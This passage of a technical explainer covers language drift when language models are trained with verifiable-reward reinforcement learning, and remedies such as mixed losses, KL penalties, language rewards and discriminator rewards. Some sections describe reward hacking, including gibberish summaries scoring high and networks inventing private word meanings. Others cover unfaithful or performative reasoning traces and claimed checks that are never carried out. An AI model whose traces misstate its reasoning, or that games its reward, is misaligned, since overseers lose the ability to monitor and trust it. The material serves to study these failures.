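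Reinforcement learning deals with exposure bias directly because the model trains on its own text. If a loop keeps the model from reaching the answer, the attempt fails and the loop becomes less likely. But loops and odd phrases that don't affect the answer go uncorrected.

### Why later reinforcement learning can undo the repair

Demonstrations used only before reinforcement learning determine its starting point but do not affect its objective. Sullivan and Koller's first theorem, that drift under RLVR has no upper limit, holds for any starting model, even one that has just been trained on perfect human data.

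DeepSeek trained a small version of R1 on the same cold-start data as R1, but it still gradually lost language consistency when trained without a language reward, so the cold start at best slowed the language mixing. Damani and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on human stories, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on whether a model judge picked the new story over a human one. Afterwards, more than half of the model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with about a tenth of the human stories. About 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none before reinforcement learning.

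RL's Razor, the tendency of reinforcement learning to stay close to its starting point, should limit such changes. A short run may change very little. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) fine-tuned a model on 1,200 correct demonstrations and then ran GRPO for 60 steps. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning added only 0.22 percentage points on familiar kinds of problem (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones.

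Sagtani and Garg noticed that the fine-tuned model usually repeated the same mistake in every attempt at a question. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails. Such a model is likely to keep its style but gains little from reinforcement learning. The style is more at risk on tasks where the attempts vary and the model can learn more. Their sixty steps of training is also very short compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, and they report accuracy, not how natural the text was.

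### Training on both signals at once

Instead of using demonstrations only at the start, a developer can keep them in the loss throughout reinforcement learning:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\right]$$

The first term rewards the model's own correct attempts, the second is the SFT loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the demonstrations. With $A$ for an attempt's advantage, training moves the parameters in the direction

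$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\right]$$

A demonstration therefore works like an extra attempt whose advantage is always $\lambda$, so the model learns from a question even when all its own attempts fail.

The combined loss also limits drift. If training never leaves the combined loss higher than it was at the start, the SFT loss can rise by at most $1/\lambda$, because the average reward lies between 0 and 1 and so can improve by at most 1. The proof of Sullivan and Koller's second theorem still works when the SFT loss can rise by this much, so the drift has a finite limit.

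The protection this gives depends on $\lambda$. If the demonstrations are 500 tokens long, $\lambda = 0.1$ lets the SFT loss rise by at most 10 per response, or 0.02 per token, which is hardly noticeable. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the limit is 2 per token, enough for the typical probability of a token in the demonstrations to fall to about a seventh of its original value. The limit also covers only the kind of text in the demonstrations. If they consist of finished programs without reasoning, the model's reasoning trace can still drift freely.

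### An early test on news summaries

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher tested a mixed loss long before the term RLVR existed. They trained small neural networks to summarise news, using about 287,000 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles with reference summaries.

They first trained a model on the reference summaries alone. Starting from this model, they then compared reinforcement learning on its own with a mixture of both losses. The reward was ROUGE-L, a score for how much of the reference summary's wording appears in the model's summary in the same order. For each article, the model wrote one summary $y^s$ by sampling and another, $\hat{y}$, by always choosing the most probable word. The reinforcement learning loss was

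$$L_{\mathrm{RL}} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^s_t \mid x,\, y^s_1, \dots, y^s_{t-1})$$

so a sampled summary became more likely if it scored higher than the other one. The mixed loss was

$$L_{\mathrm{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\mathrm{RL}} + (1-\gamma)L_{\mathrm{SFT}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

The weight on the demonstrations is tiny partly because $\gamma$ also corrects for the different sizes of the two losses. The difference between two ROUGE scores is usually small, while the SFT loss adds up over a whole summary.

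To find out how the results read, Paulus and colleagues picked 100 test articles and had five people on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate each summary from 1 to 10. The raters did not know which model had written it:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
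| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Reinforcement learning alone gave the best overlap scores but by far the least readable summaries. One of them, about a Formula 1 race, breaks down towards the end into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." Its ROUGE-1 score was 50, higher than that of either of the other models' summaries of the same article. The paper's abstract reports both the score of 41.16 and higher human ratings for the model's summaries, but these results come from different models.

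Both versions started from the same fine-tuned model, so this is unusually direct evidence that reinforcement learning can undo fine-tuning, and that keeping demonstrations in the loss can prevent it. The fall from 6.76 to 4.18 is large, but the rise from 6.76 to 7.04 is much smaller, and the ratings were published without error margins. The results include no rating for the human summaries, so we can't tell from them how close the mixed model came to human writing.

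Readable summaries were not always accurate. In the same Formula 1 example, the mixed model generated the nonsensical claim that the driver Jenson Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". The summary from the model trained only on reference summaries included a made-up visit to Azerbaijan.

Paulus and colleagues' setup also differed from today's RLVR in important ways. ROUGE compares a summary with one human version, so it rewards particular words instead of checking a fact. The networks were tiny by current standards and produced no reasoning trace. The researchers also blocked any three-word sequence from appearing twice in a summary, because the human summaries almost never repeated one. This rule would have hidden some looping of the kind that Damani and colleagues later saw in stories.

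### Demonstrations as help with hard problems

Newer work often mixes demonstrations into RLVR for a different reason, to help the model get started on problems it never solves by itself. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) describes one such method, FEST, which applies GRPO to problems with answers only while also training on a handful of problems with full demonstrations.

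For the demonstrations, FEST adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model to prefer one response over another. The standard DPO loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ controls how strongly the comparison counts. In FEST, $y^+$ is the demonstration and $y^-$ is the model's own attempt.

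This comparison could teach natural wording as well as correct reasoning, because it favours whatever distinguishes the demonstration from the model's text. But learning natural wording this way depends on a person having written the demonstration, and FEST requires only an expert solution, which could come from a stronger model.

FEST also reduces the weight of the demonstrations during training. This makes sense if the demonstrations are meant to help the model reach its first successes, since it can later learn from its own. Preventing drift calls for the opposite schedule. The limit on the rise in the SFT loss, $1/\lambda$, grows without bound as $\lambda$ shrinks, so it is loosest late in training, when small changes have had the most time to add up.

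A developer who wanted natural text would probably keep the weight constant and use human demonstrations. Paulus and colleagues' summaries are still the clearest test of that approach, and their ratings are worth repeating with a modern reasoning model.

### Readable reasoning and unwarranted trust

Making a trace sound human can also mislead people, and DeepSeek concedes that R1's first-person style may earn "unwarranted trust".

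One of the maths examples in its second SFT dataset contains both useful and decorative human touches. The phrase "Hmm, okay, let me break this down" gives the reader nothing to check. Near the end, a promise to verify the answer, $n = 12$, is followed by the calculation $\sqrt{12^4 + 17^2} = 145$. A model could learn to write such a promise without doing the calculation, and a hurried reader might find it just as reassuring.

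For some non-reasoning tasks, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the traces following a style guide that specified short paragraphs, a conversational tone and attention to the user's unstated needs. The traces' friendly, thoughtful manner was designed for the reader, and DeepSeek calls them artificial, but it found that they also helped the model interpret requests more precisely.

Even a clear and sober trace may be unfaithful, meaning that it may not describe the reasoning that led to the answer. Sullivan and Koller point to two recent studies of this problem. Boppana and colleagues (2026) examine performative reasoning, which a model writes after it has in effect settled on its answer. Baherwani and colleagues (2026) examine reasoning that never appears in the trace. Replacing a trace with one from another question, as Sullivan and Koller did, can show that the model uses its trace, but not that the trace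 contains everything that influenced the answer.

They also describe how pressure for human-like traces might make this worse. Suppose typical human reasoning about a certain kind of problem leads to the wrong answer. If training keeps the traces typical while rewarding right answers, the model has to write faulty reasoning and then give a correct answer that doesn't follow from it. The trace would be readable, but its words would no longer mean what a reader takes them to mean.

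A model could avoid this by learning to write like the people who do solve such problems. Their solutions would be rare among human texts but still natural and honest. The danger is greater if the demonstrations contain only common mistakes, or if no person has ever solved the problem.

DeepSeek could have made R1 readable without making it sound so much like a person. Readers need a trace in one language, with complete sentences and steps they can check. This doesn't require words like "I" or "Hmm", which annotators could leave out when they rewrite a trace.

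## Penalties for moving away from human language

Keeping demonstrations in the loss, as Paulus and colleagues did, requires human examples of the task. A developer who has none can use a penalty instead, usually the KL penalty. It lowers the objective as the policy's word choices move away from those of a second, frozen model.

### Reward minus a KL penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse the standard objective:

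$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, typically a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training programs estimate the divergence from the tokens that the policy writes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the penalty for a single token as roughly

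$$\beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

If the policy gives "marinade" a probability of 10% and the reference model gives it 0.01%, the penalty for writing that word is $\beta \ln 1000$, or about $6.9\beta$. A word with the same probability under both models has no penalty.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was an early application of the KL penalty to language models. The team trained GPT-2 to continue book passages in a positive or vividly descriptive style, with a reward based on people's choices among four continuations. People judged only the style, and the team relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When the reward was instead an automatic sentiment score, letting the policy move further from the reference model gave higher scores but less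 natural text. RLVR with a KL penalty similarly uses a verifier to check the answer and the comparison with the reference model to constrain the wording.

To see what the penalty does, take the model from the discussion of RL's Razor. Of its attempts, 30% are correct and in plain language, 10% are correct but mix languages, and 60% are wrong. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy under the objective is

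$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is $e^2 \approx 7.39$ for correct attempts and 1 for wrong ones. The three groups then have weights of 2.22, 0.74 and 0.60, and dividing by their sum gives 62%, 21% and 17%. The table compares this policy with some alternatives:

| Policy | Plain, right | Mixed, right | Wrong | Reward | KL | Objective, β = 0.5 | Objective, β = 0.001 |
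|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.4000 |
| Best for β = 0.5 | 62% | 21% | 17% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.8309 |
| Right, original mixture | 75% | 25% | 0% | 1 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.9991 |
| Right, always mixed | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 2.30 | −0.15 | 0.9977 |

In the best policy, plain correct attempts are still three times as common as mixed ones for every value of $\beta$, because the formula multiplies both by the same factor. Without the penalty, the last two policies would be equally good, since both are always right. Korbak and colleagues use the fact that the penalty preserves this ratio to explain why models trained with a KL penalty keep the fluency and variety of the original. But it also means that the penalty can't improve on the reference model's wording, so the best policy's correct answers will mix languages just as often as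 the reference model's.

The last column uses a $\beta$ of 0.001, the value *DeepSeek-R1* reports for R1-Zero and for the first reinforcement learning stage of R1. At this value, mixing languages in every answer lowers the objective by only 0.0014 compared with keeping the original mixture. If constant mixing raised accuracy by even 0.2 percentage points, the objective would favor it. This estimate is rough at best, because GRPO rescales the rewards and real responses vary in many more ways, but a penalty this weak probably does little to protect style.

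Choosing a stronger penalty isn't straightforward. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same penalty coefficient $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen distance. Reward also tends to grow more slowly as the policy moves further from the reference model. Korbak and colleagues cite a finding by Bai and colleagues (2022) that reward rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain would take four times the divergence.

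### The reference model as a moving anchor

The penalty doesn't use human text directly, so it keeps the policy close to human language only if the reference model learned from human text. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reference model for the book passages on web text and then on a collection of books, when models wrote very little of either. R1's first reinforcement learning stage, however, started from Dev1, and a penalty for moving away from Dev1 preserves the style of the cold-start data, which was mostly written by models.

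Even with a perfectly human reference model, the penalty measures something different from Sullivan and Koller's language drift, because the policy comes first in the penalty's KL divergence. A policy that always gives the same well-written solution has infinite drift, but if the reference model would write that solution 1% of the time, the KL divergence is only $\ln 100$, about 4.6. The penalty is therefore much larger for gibberish than for a loss of variety. This suits reasoning traces, where gibberish is the main worry, better than stories.

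DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, or 25 times before the end of R1-Zero's 10,400 steps. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* explains that a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that DeepSeek wanted to balance room for exploration against stable training. For a similar reason, DeepSeek kept the penalty out of the reward. PPO, GRPO's predecessor, includes it in the reward, where it accumulates from token to token and may discourage long reasoning.

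In theory, replacing the reference only weakens the penalty. If the policy reached the best solution before each replacement, after $n$ periods it would be the best policy for a fixed reference and a penalty coefficient of $\beta/n$. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, accuracy would be 83% after one period, 97% after two and 99.6% after three, and the ratio of plain to mixed answers would stay at three to one.

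Real training doesn't follow the formula so exactly, and a moving reference makes accidental changes permanent. It limits how fast the policy can drift, but not how far. Suppose that mixing appears in 25% of correct answers at first and rises by two percentage points in each period. After 25 periods it appears in 75%. The divergence in this one habit is then 0.55 when measured against the original model, but it never exceeds about 0.001 when measured against a reference that is one period old.

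### A translation game with drifting English

Before reasoning models existed, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, tested a related penalty in a setting where they could measure drift. They used two small translation networks. The first translated a French image caption into English, and the second translated this English into German. Both had first learned from human translations of TED talks. During the game, the second network learned to make the correct German caption more probable, and the first received the reward

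$$r = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid \text{English})$$

where $p_B$ is the second network's probability. The English message resembles a reasoning trace, because it affects the reward only through the answer that follows it. But the dataset also contained human English captions, so the researchers could check what had happened to the English.

They then added a reward for the message's likelihood under a language model trained on ordinary English, $\beta_{LM} \log p_{LM}(\text{English})$. In other runs they added a reward based on a network that matches captions with images, which was higher when the English message fitted the picture. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The language model here had learned from Wikipedia:

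| Training | French to English | French to German, via English |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second network trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Reward for the German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| German and images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| German and language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| German, language model and images | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Rewarding only the German improved it by 8 points but worsened the English by 15. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the first network wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. In one run it used "punk" to mean "child", writing it in 15 of the 35 captions whose human version contained "child". In the published examples, the second network correctly translated "punk" as "kind", the German for "child". The training data never used "punk" in this sense, so the two networks must have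 developed this usage during the game.

The language model repaired the grammar much more than the meaning. Lee and colleagues counted how often the first network produced a word that appeared in the human translation. With the language model, this rose from 57% to 72% for determiners, such as "the", but only from 38% to 39% for nouns, and it fell from 32% to 21% for adjectives. Adding the images raised it to 43% for nouns and 33% for adjectives.

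This happened because the language model evaluated the English sentence without the French. Lee and colleagues give the example of a message about two elephants and a lion, which could become "democracy is a political system". The sentence is good English, and the second network could learn to translate it as a caption about animals. Checking the sentence against a picture of the animals rules out this code, because the two don't match.

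The language model reward also had an exploit of its own. The network overused common words and added stray quotation marks, which are frequent in the text that language models learn from but rare in captions. A KL penalty is less open to this, since

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right] + H(\pi_\theta)$$

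where $H$ is the entropy of the policy's responses. The first term is a reward for likelihood and the second is a reward for variety. (Lee and colleagues rewarded entropy too, but with a separate weight.) The reference model in a KL penalty also takes the prompt into account. A French-to-English reference would give "punk" a very low probability as a translation of "enfant", so a strong KL penalty might have prevented that change of meaning without any images.

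The images added only about two points to the English score, similar to the spread between runs (standard deviations of 1.25 and 1.91 over three runs). The score also partly measures whether the network writes in the style of image captions. With a language model trained on captions, the score was 25.05 without images and 26.24 with them, probably in part because the network learned that style.

Most reasoning problems have no picture to compare with the text, but in mathematics, checking intermediate statements could serve a similar purpose. For example, a calculator could be used to show that "2 - 25 = 23", which Sullivan and Koller's Llama model wrote, is false, although a language model might not score the sentence around it as unusual.

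### Training on several tasks at once

Training on several tasks that use the same words can also keep meanings stable. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) proved this for a simple game in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". An executor reads the message and pushes a button. The reward depends only on whether that button is the correct one, which is red for the triangle and blue for the square.

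The pair can win every time if the instructor always sends the right message and the executor obeys, or if the instructor always sends the wrong message and the executor does the opposite. Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor sends the right message and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor obeys. Jacob and colleagues show that training leads to the reversed meanings if $\theta_I + \theta_E < 1$ at the start. For example, an executor that starts out obeying 60% of the time will unlearn the meaning of "red" if the instructor starts out right only 30% of the time.

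A second task can be added in which the shapes call for the opposite buttons, with its own instructor but the same executor. If both instructors start with the same habits, the second one is right 70% of the time, and their effects on the executor cancel. The executor still obeys more often than not, so both instructors learn to send the right messages, which makes obeying more rewarding. The messages keep their human meanings however badly the instructors begin, as long as the executor starts out obeying more than 50% of the time.

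Jacob and colleagues also tried this in a strategy game. The instructor chose from 500 commands written by human players, so the grammar could not drift, and the executor controlled an army. After training on one version of the rules, the executor often built a different unit from the one commanded. The meaning of "swordman" was especially likely to change, because spearmen were slightly stronger and executors that built them by mistake won more often. The probabilities of building the wrong unit summed to 2.98 across unit types. With three versions of the rules and a shared executor, the sum fell to 1.98 and the win rate under the original rules rose from 65.7% to 76.5%.

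Many reasoning models train on a wide range of tasks, so they may benefit somewhat from this effect. However, the proof relies on separate instructors and a shared executor. In a reasoning model, the same parameters write the trace and use it to produce the answer, so a word's meaning could change in every task at once.

### The language-consistency reward

DeepSeek's language reward for R1 is a simpler measure against mixed languages. It is the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language:

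$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

This requires no demonstrations and no reference model. To see how it changes training, take four attempts at a question, one of which mixes languages, and suppose that a fifth of the words in the mixed one are Chinese. GRPO then gives these advantages:

| Attempt | Accuracy reward | Language reward | Total | Advantage |
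|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, right | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.21 |
| English and Chinese, right | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.77 |
| English, wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.99 |
| English, wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.99 |

The mixed attempt still has a positive advantage, so training reinforces it, but less than before. The language reward matters more when all four attempts are right. Without it, such a group would have no effect on training, but with it the mixed attempt gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. The same happens when all four are wrong, so training then reinforces three wrong answers for being in English. This may be one way the reward lowers accuracy.

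DeepSeek tested how the language reward affects accuracy by running reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the small version of R1, with and without the reward for about 5,000 steps. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the reward stopped the gradual decline in language consistency. Accuracy with the reward was comparable on AIME and slightly lower on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek published curves but did not give a number for the drop. The LiveCodeBench plot covers only the range from about 38% to 50%, so the drop cannot be much more than 12 points, and the description "slight" suggests it is far smaller. No error margins are given, so the difference could be due to chance.

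Other work on multilingual models also suggests that the reward can reduce accuracy. *Think Natively* (2025) reports that removing the language-consistency reward from a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved its accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English. Part of the loss under the reward probably comes from making the model reason in its weaker languages, not from making its reasoning readable. In *x1* (2026), responses in which language mixing had increased showed a gain of 0.85% on a multilingual version of AIME, compared with 0.11% for those in which it had decreased. The difference is small, and it doesn't show that the mixing caused the gains.

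It also matters how the reward is calculated and which part of the response it covers. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) compares a reward for the proportion of target-language words with a fixed bonus of 0.5 for responses that are mostly in the target language. Responses must reach a minimum length to earn the bonus, because a model could otherwise earn it with a few words. DeepSeek's reward covers only the trace, but the final answer can be in the wrong language even when the trace isn't. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested two small reasoning models, including the one from DeepSeek's experiment, by letting them reason in any language but asking for the answer in a particular one. On the hardest problems, DeepSeek's model answered in the requested language less than 90% of the time for six of the eight languages.

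The reward does not penalize the stranger kinds of drift. A trace that repeats "illusions" twenty times gets the full reward because every word is English.

### Whether limiting drift must cost accuracy

Sullivan and Koller see the slight loss in DeepSeek's experiment as consistent with their third theorem. Let $\mathcal{B}(\epsilon)$ be the set of all models whose drift is at most $\epsilon$, and let $\mathcal{R}(\pi)$ be a model's expected reward. According to Theorem 3, for every $\epsilon$ there is a larger number $\delta$ such that

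$$\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{B}(\delta)} \mathcal{R}(\pi) > \max_{\pi \in \mathcal{B}(\epsilon)} \mathcal{R}(\pi)$$

So whatever limit a developer sets on drift, a looser limit would allow a higher reward.

The proof starts with a policy $\pi^*$ that always gives the answer most likely to be correct. No policy earns a higher reward, but its drift is infinite because people sometimes give other answers. The proof then blends a little of $\pi^*$ into the best model within the limit $\epsilon$. The blend earns a higher reward than that model, so it must lie outside the limit. Its drift is still finite because it gives every possible text some probability, and this drift can serve as $\delta$.

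The wording of the trace plays no part in this argument. Suppose that people solve a certain problem 80% of the time, and that a model writes exactly the solutions people write, in the same proportions, except that it produces the wrong ones less often. If the model is wrong with probability $\eta$, its drift on this problem is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{1-\eta} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{\eta}$$

| Accuracy | Drift |
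|---|---|
| 80% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.43 |
| 99.9% | 0.88 |
| 99.9999% | 2.26 |
| 100% | infinite |

Every solution this model writes is one that a person might have written, and its correct answers follow from correct human reasoning. Yet its drift grows without bound as its accuracy approaches 100%. Theorem 3 would therefore be true even if writing readable prose did not reduce accuracy. Limiting drift can also reduce accuracy very little. For example, a limit of 0.43 still allows this model 99% accuracy.

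Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all the drift in Theorem 3 can come from the answers while the traces stay the same. They still count this as drift because, on problems that people usually get wrong, it would mean right answers after faulty reasoning. A model that imitates the few people who succeed avoids this mismatch. If people solve a problem only 1% of the time, such a model can reach 99% accuracy while still writing human prose, with a drift of about 4.5.

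A model that solves an unsolved problem has to write something new, but it can write the proof in ordinary textbook English. Sullivan and Koller's measure compares whole texts, including their content, so it counts both original ideas and invented words as drift.

The result also depends on putting the human distribution first in the divergence. With the policy first, as in a KL penalty, a model that writes only the correct human solutions has a finite divergence: $\ln(1/0.8)$, or about 0.22, in the first example and $\ln(1/0.01)$, or about 4.6, in the second. A limit below these values would still reduce accuracy, but raising the limit above them would not improve accuracy further.

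Sullivan and Koller say that they do not know how steeply the attainable reward rises with drift, and that a small amount of drift may be enough in practice. They report no experiments on Theorem 3 but plan to add some. Their abstract nevertheless suggests that developers cannot make the reasoning of frontier models easier to monitor without harming performance. That may be true, for instance if unusual wording helps a model reason, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Testing it would mean training the same model under several strengths of pressure towards readable traces, and measuring its accuracy and how well people can follow its reasoning. DeepSeek's experiment comes fairly close, but it covers one small model and only the choice of language.

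## How a discriminator trained on human text becomes part of the reward

A KL penalty can at best preserve the wording of its reference model, and DeepSeek's language reward covers only one property, which its developers chose in advance. Human demonstrations can do more if a second model, called a discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from the policy's outputs. The policy then receives a higher reward for outputs that the discriminator rates as more likely to be human. Damani and colleagues combine such a discriminator with a verifier in a method called Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL).

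### From generated images to imitation

The idea comes from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two models together, a generator that turns random noise into an image and a discriminator that estimates the probability that an image comes from the real data. They compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, because progress by either side forces the other to improve.

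A short calculation gives the discriminator's best output. Suppose that an image has probability $a$ in the real data and $b$ under the generator. The discriminator's output $D$ for this image adds $a \ln D + b \ln(1-D)$ to its training score, which is highest at

$$D = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The discriminator should give a score of 0.75 to an image that is three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output. If the generator reproduces the data exactly, every image should get 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that exact reproduction is the generator's only optimum.

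Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied the idea to behaviour. Their policies learned nine simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure move, without any reward from the task. They learned from recordings of experts, which were programs trained with reinforcement learning rather than people. The discriminator compared the policy's actions with the expert's, and reinforcement learning used its output as the learning signal. On the humanoid task, the policy matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while copying the expert's actions one at a time, which corresponds to SFT, never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance.

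An image generator learns from how a tiny change in each pixel would change the discriminator's output. A token can't change by a tiny amount, so a text generator can't learn this way directly. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the finished text, so the discriminator's output can serve as the reward.

### One step of VARL

The policy and the discriminator begin as separate copies of the same model. The discriminator has an extra output layer that produces a single probability. Each training step then goes as follows:

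1. The policy writes eight attempts at each of 128 prompts.
2. The verifier checks every attempt. For bug fixing it runs unit tests, and for stories it is a model that judges whether the new story is better than the human one.
3. A function $\phi$, called the feature map, extracts the part or properties of each attempt that the discriminator will see.
4. Each attempt $y$ at a prompt $x$ receives the reward

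$$R(x, y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ is correct}] \cdot D(\phi(y), x)$$

5. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of human demonstrations and correct attempts by the policy.
6. GRPO updates the policy, and the next step begins.

The discriminator's training data excludes wrong attempts. If it included them, the discriminator could learn to recognise human programs by whether they work, which the verifier already checks.

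The following example shows how the reward changes an update. The discriminator's outputs are invented, and the advantage is simply the reward minus the group's mean, because Damani and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation:

| Attempted repair | Tests | D | RLVR reward | RLVR advantage | VARL reward | VARL advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | pass | 0.6 | 1 | +0.50 | 0.6 | +0.425 |
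| Complete rewrite | pass | 0.1 | 1 | +0.50 | 0.1 | −0.075 |
| Small change | fail | 0.7 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.175 |
| Complete rewrite | fail | 0.1 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.175 |

RLVR reinforces both working repairs equally. VARL reinforces the small change and makes the working rewrite, whose reward is below the group's average, slightly less likely. If the rewrite were the only attempt to pass, its advantage would be +0.075 and VARL would reinforce it. So the policy can learn from a successful but unnatural attempt when the group has no better one. Unlike under plain RLVR, the policy can also learn from a group in which every attempt passes, because the discriminator's outputs still differ.

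### What the reward measures

The discriminator sees one output at a time, but its best answer depends on how common that kind of output is. Let $\rho(z)$ be the share of human outputs with feature $z$, and $\pi(z)$ the share of the policy's correct outputs with that feature. By the earlier calculation, the best discriminator outputs $\rho(z)/(\rho(z)+\pi(z))$. Averaged over the policy's correct outputs, this gives a quantity that Damani and colleagues call the affinity:

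$$A(\pi,\rho) = \sum_z \pi(z)\,\frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_z \frac{(\rho(z)-\pi(z))^2}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}$$

The last sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero when they are the same, so the affinity reaches its maximum of 1/2 when the policy's features have the same distribution as those of the human outputs. The affinity is 0 when the two have no features in common.

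Wrong outputs earn nothing, so the average reward over all outputs is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \alpha \cdot A(\pi, \rho)$$

where $\alpha$ is the pass rate, the share of outputs that the verifier accepts. The paper defines $\pi(z)$ over all the policy's outputs, but this formula holds in general only if the shares are taken among the correct ones. The two can differ considerably. If small repairs fail more often than rewrites, they will be rarer among the correct outputs than among all outputs. The algorithm itself uses the right shares, since the discriminator never trains on wrong attempts.

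Consider the ominous stories that became so common under RLVR. Suppose that 10% of human stories are ominous and 50% of the policy's successful ones are, and that the discriminator sees only this feature. It should output $0.1/(0.1+0.5) \approx 0.167$ for an ominous story and $0.9/(0.9+0.5) \approx 0.643$ for any other. The affinity is the average of the two, about 0.405. A policy with the human mixture that passes 65% of the time earns $0.65 \times 0.5 = 0.325$ on average, so the ominous policy needs a pass rate of $0.325/0.405$, or about 80%, to earn as much. The table repeats the calculation for other shares:

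| Ominous share of the policy's stories | D, ominous | D, others | Affinity | Pass rate needed to earn 0.325 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.474 | 69% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 65% |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.469 | 69% |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.405 | 80% |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.253 | impossible |

An ominous story gets a lower reward only while such stories are more common in the policy's output than in human writing. Once their share falls to the human level of 10%, an ominous story gets the same reward as any other. VARL can therefore discourage uniform prose, which a judge that reads one story at a time cannot detect.

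The protection is weaker for rare kinds of text. If the policy stopped writing ominous stories, its affinity would fall only to 0.474, and a pass rate of 69% would make up for it. The discriminator would then give an ominous story a probability of 1, but the policy can't earn this reward without writing one. This is a reason to start from a model that has already learned from varied demonstrations, as Damani and colleagues did for stories by applying SFT first.

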